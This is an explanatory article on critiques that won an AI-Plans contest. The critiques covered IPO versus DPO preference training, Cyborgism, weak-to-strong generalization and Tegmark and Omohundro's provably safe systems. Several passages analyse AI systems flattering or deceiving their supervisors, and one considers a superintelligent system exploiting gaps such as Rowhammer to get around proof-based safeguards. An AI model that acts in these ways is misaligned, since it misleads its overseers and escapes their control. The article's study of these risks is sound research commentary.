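AI-Plans published names, critiques and judges' reasons together for only one of the three contests, December's. No list of the August or September winners has turned up. Kumar linked to the 11 finished August critiques but didn't name a winner. When AI-Plans announced the December event, it pointed entrants to September's "previous winning critiques" without saying who wrote them.

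### Lorenzo Venieri on learning from human preferences

Venieri's winning entry assessed *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Azar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a change to how developers train chatbots on people's choices.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores individual responses, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. A penalty called the KL term grows as the chatbot moves away from the reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this training. A setting written τ controls the weight of the penalty.

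The difficulty comes from turning choices into scores. Reward models usually assume that the gap between two responses' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. If people always prefer the same response, only an infinite gap fits the data. This does limited damage in RLHF because the reward model never fits the choices perfectly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) lacks this protection because it trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues warned that DPO may "converge to deterministic actions", meaning the chatbot always gives the same response.

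Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets a limit. Let h measure how far training has moved the chatbot toward the preferred response:

h = log(π(preferred) / π(rejected)) − log(πref(preferred) / πref(rejected))

Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives a response, and πref is the same probability for the reference model. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a single comparison, the losses are:

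DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−τh))

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

The DPO loss keeps shrinking as h grows, so if one response is always preferred in the data, training pushes the rejected response's probability toward zero, whatever the value of τ. The IPO loss reaches zero at h = 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ = 0.1, and rises again beyond that point. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the chatbot should end up about 148 (e^5) times as likely to give the preferred response as the rejected one.

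| h | Odds if the reference model is indifferent | DPO loss (τ = 0.1) | IPO loss (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.313 | 25 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10^21 to 1 | 0.007 | 2,025 |

IPO sets a lower target when people disagree. If 70% of them prefer a response, the target falls to 2, or odds of about 7 to 1. Azar and colleagues also compared the methods on a small artificial problem. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports that DPO could overfit on that problem and that IPO could avoid overfitting.

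Venieri described this problem correctly and then considered how IPO might affect alignment. It might reduce faults that reinforcement learning seems to make worse, such as flattery and deception, and developers could use τ to control how close the chatbot stays to the original model. Venieri also listed problems that IPO would not solve, such as collecting good feedback and representing people with different values. IPO would probably make learned preferences harder to examine, because they would be inside the chatbot instead of in a separate reward model that developers can test.

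Park thought the critique summarized the paper concisely and comprehensively. Soares called it a "fine myopic summary" and gave it 5, his joint highest mark. He wanted more on "notkilleveryoneism", a slang term for the problem of keeping advanced AI from killing everyone. The anonymous judge found a lot of useful information but also "several false or ungrounded claims", which the judge didn't identify.

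The claim about staying close to the original model is a likely candidate. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not either probability itself. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a 40% chance. A chatbot that gives them 1.48% and 0.01% has the right ratio and an IPO loss of zero, yet it puts over 98% of its probability on responses that nobody compared. The full objective includes a penalty for this, so Venieri's claim holds in theory, but a limited set of comparisons may not enforce it.

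Venieri also credited IPO with no longer replacing comparisons with a score for each response, which is only half right. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as ordinary RLHF with a different score, the chance that people prefer a response to one drawn from the reference model. If raters prefer flattery, flattering responses will also score highly under IPO, so avoiding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself remove the incentive to flatter.

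The critique's main point has held up better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in one of its training methods and explains its advantage in much the same way: DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL term, whereas a preference probability can't exceed 1. But this limit can also keep IPO from correcting a reference model that starts out badly wrong. A proof in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) implies that if the reference model favors the worse response by more than 148 to 1, a chatbot trained perfectly with τ = 0.1 will still favor it. If the ratio started at 1,000 to 1, for example, training would only reduce it to about 7 to 1.

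Developers also influence the result by choosing which responses people compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the finished model from people's preferences, the reference model and the way developers sample responses. Suppose people always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the responses used as opponents are 80% B, 10% A and 10% C, A wins 85% of the time and C wins 15% (counting a response against itself as half a win). With τ = 0.1 and an indifferent reference model, IPO then makes A about 1,100 times as likely as C, although everyone prefers C to A. Venieri's critique mentions only τ as a control.

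### NicholasKees and janus on *Cyborgism*

*Cyborgism* is a proposal for using language models in alignment research without turning them into agents, systems that pursue goals on their own. A model trained only to predict text has no stable goals, easily loses track of a long document and produces very uneven work. Developers tend to see these as faults to correct, but NicholasKees and janus thought that correcting them would speed the development of dangerous agents, and that a person could supply the missing judgment instead.

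Their main example is Loom, a tool janus built that generates several continuations of a text and arranges them as a tree. The model writes most of the text, and the user steers it by abandoning bad branches, continuing promising ones and occasionally writing a few words. Janus described this as useful mainly for exploring ideas and learning how models behave, and admitted that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research.

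The text of the second-placed critique has not been found. In the archived results, the judges' marks come directly after its heading. Park called the entry "very comprehensive", and Segerie thought it was good work with "too many bullet points". Soares gave it 5, but no explanation survives.

It is therefore uncertain whether the entry came from the pair's own post. The post's section on how the plan might fail would have been an obvious source, but it is nearly all prose, so Segerie's complaint suggests that the entry was at least not a straight copy. The organizers congratulated the pair by name in the list of winners, which makes a mistaken credit less likely.

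The post includes a fairly candid list of risks. The method might not help much, since most of the evidence for it was anecdotal. It might also lead researchers to build agents by accident, because a tool usually becomes more useful when it is given a little more of the work. Other AI researchers could also use the same tools to build more powerful systems faster, which the post calls the "weakest link" in its thinking about risk.

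Commenters raised two further objections. One commenter, apparently the AI researcher David Scott Krueger, wrote that nobody knows how to tell whether a person remains in control of the combined system. NicholasKees and janus define a cyborg as a system in which only the human steers, so this objection concerns the plan's central requirement. A model's suggestions influence what its user thinks of next, even when the user chooses every branch.

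Another commenter invoked Amdahl's law, a rule about how much one can speed up a process by speeding up part of it. If a fraction s of the work still proceeds at human speed and the rest becomes k times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If half the work stays at human speed, even an infinitely fast model can only double the pace. The commenter would have been "very surprised" by a 50% improvement, which amounts to assuming that at least two-thirds of the work can't be sped up. Nobody in the thread measured that share. The objection also matters less if the method helps people have ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had, as the pair mainly hoped it would.

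AI developers have since put much of their effort into autonomous agents, the approach that NicholasKees and janus wanted to avoid. The two were right to expect a strong temptation to automate the person's part of the work, though this trend doesn't show that their method fails.

### Momom2 and AIPanic on weak-to-strong generalization

The third-placed critique examined a plan that addresses a different problem with human feedback. People may be unable to judge the work of a system much more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak model in place of the human.

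They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out the best it could do. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

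If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct answers, the recovered share is one half. If the strong model only matched the weak model, the share would be zero.

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the loss included an extra term that rewarded confident predictions. Results on the ChatGPT data were much poorer, and no method worked consistently in all three settings.

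Momom2 and AIPanic liked the paper's caution and its experimental approach. They thought it justified more research but wasn't a solution, and they wondered whether the early gains had been the easy ones. They also complained that chess was too narrow to be a relevant test and that the models had probably seen some of the test material before, a problem Burns and colleagues didn't "seem to have addressed".

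The complaint about chess is weak, and Soares said it was wrong. A chess puzzle has a known answer, so it is easy to check whether a student model repeats its teacher's mistakes. Including chess also showed that the best method depends on the task. The confidence term worked best on language, but for chess the best method was to train a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before.

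The complaint about contamination is better, although the critics overlooked that Burns and colleagues list "pretraining leakage" as a limitation. Their models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of human-level performance on these kinds of task. Future models may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. This concern is broader than test questions appearing in the training data, but both problems could make the recovered share look too high, because a student model that has already learned the answer can more easily ignore a wrong label.

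Segerie agreed with the critics' analysis apart from some minor points. The anonymous judge thought the critics were "far too pessimistic", because the strong model didn't simply copy the weak model's errors, even without the confidence term. The judge considered this substantial evidence against the fear that a model will learn to predict what its human supervisor would say instead of what is true.

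The judge was right about the result but probably drew too strong a conclusion from it. Without the confidence term, GPT-4 recovered only half the gap, so the weak labels were still limiting its performance. Burns and colleagues also warn that copying the weak model's mistakes may be unusually easy to avoid in their setup. A strong model has had little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes, but a future model will probably know a lot about how people make theirs.

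Soares objected that the critique was superficial and didn't address which of the hard problems in alignment the method might help with. He slightly preferred Tetraspace's critique of the same paper, scoring it 3 and this one 2, although the other judges who scored both preferred this one. Tetraspace had argued that when the supervisor is right, training can't distinguish an honest model from one that flatters the supervisor. This argument is closer to what Soares wanted, and the better benchmarks Momom2 and AIPanic asked for seem unlikely to settle it.

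The critics had very little time, because OpenAI released the paper in the same month as the contest. AI-Plans later boasted in *AI-Plans.com* that it had been the first to publish detailed critiques of the paper. A later theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), gives some support to both the critics and the anonymous judge. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But it also identifies the weak teacher's quality as a main limit, and warns that training the strong model for too long makes it overfit the teacher's labels.

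### Alvin on provably safe systems

No critique divided the judges more than Alvin's, which Segerie gave 8.5 for accuracy and Soares gave 0. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that rivals or exceeds people at most tasks, by requiring mathematical proof that it will obey specified rules. No system, however clever, can prove something false. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could use a proof from an AI they didn't trust.

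Under their plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets a written specification. A worldwide standard would require powerful hardware to check the proof and refuse to run any code without one. Physical equipment would follow the same rule. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, wouldn't operate without a proof of safety, so a terrorist couldn't use it to make an AI-designed virus.

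Alvin objected that a proof applies to a simplified description of the world rather than the world itself. Alvin's example was Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses one row of a computer's memory until electrical interference changes data in a neighboring row. A proof that the software is correct gives no protection against it if the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents. Alvin thought a superintelligent system might find and exploit such gaps. Proofs about long series of actions in complicated surroundings would also be extremely long, and shortening them would require more simplifications.

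This is a fair reading of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro do say that formal systems can precisely model "physical, digital, and social systems", and they need this to be true for proofs to govern drones and laboratories as well as software. The objection wasn't new. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Alvin made a similar point about geometry, but added that such surprises are rare.

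Alvin doubted that a proof would remain true outside the computer. Segerie called this a good critique that could have been more technical. Soares wrote that "at a glance" it seemed to be the wrong critique. He thought the right one is that no statement about a capable AGI program would convince us it was safe, even if somebody proved it. In his view, even a proof that did hold outside the computer would be useless, because nobody knows what it should prove.

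Tegmark and Omohundro disagree with Soares about which part is hard. They divide producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They call the last two "the two really hard steps" and leave the specification to people, with help from AGI. They mention the requirement "don't drive humanity extinct" but set it aside for problems that are easier to specify, such as keeping intruders out of a computer.

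They could reply that their plan doesn't depend on a single overall statement that an AGI is safe, because hardware would check many narrower rules. That reply works for a rule such as "nobody gets in without a password". But the DNA machine would need a formal definition of a molecule that is safe for humans, which brings back Soares's problem on a smaller scale. Alvin missed this difficulty. The critique ends by suggesting proofs that an AI's actions don't significantly affect "things that we do not want to be affected", which assumes that those things would be easy to write down.

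Soares therefore had the deeper objection, but 0 for accuracy is a strange mark for Alvin, who described the plan correctly and identified a real assumption in it. The score makes sense only if "accuracy" meant finding the most important flaw.

Tegmark and Omohundro cited seL4, an operating system core that people had verified only with "gargantuan effort", and expected AI to make such work routine. They pointed to AI's progress on MetaMath, a collection of computer-checked theorems, where an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the two steps that Tegmark and Omohundro considered hardest look more achievable than they did in 2023. The gains should come first in simpler settings such as cybersecurity, where Alvin expected proof to work best.

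Alvin's objection still applies, because a proof about software holds only under its assumptions. Even if somebody proves that a program never crashes with a memory error, for instance, a Rowhammer attack could still corrupt the memory it runs on. Soares's objection also still applies, because "this AGI is safe" is harder to state precisely than "this program never crashes with a memory error".
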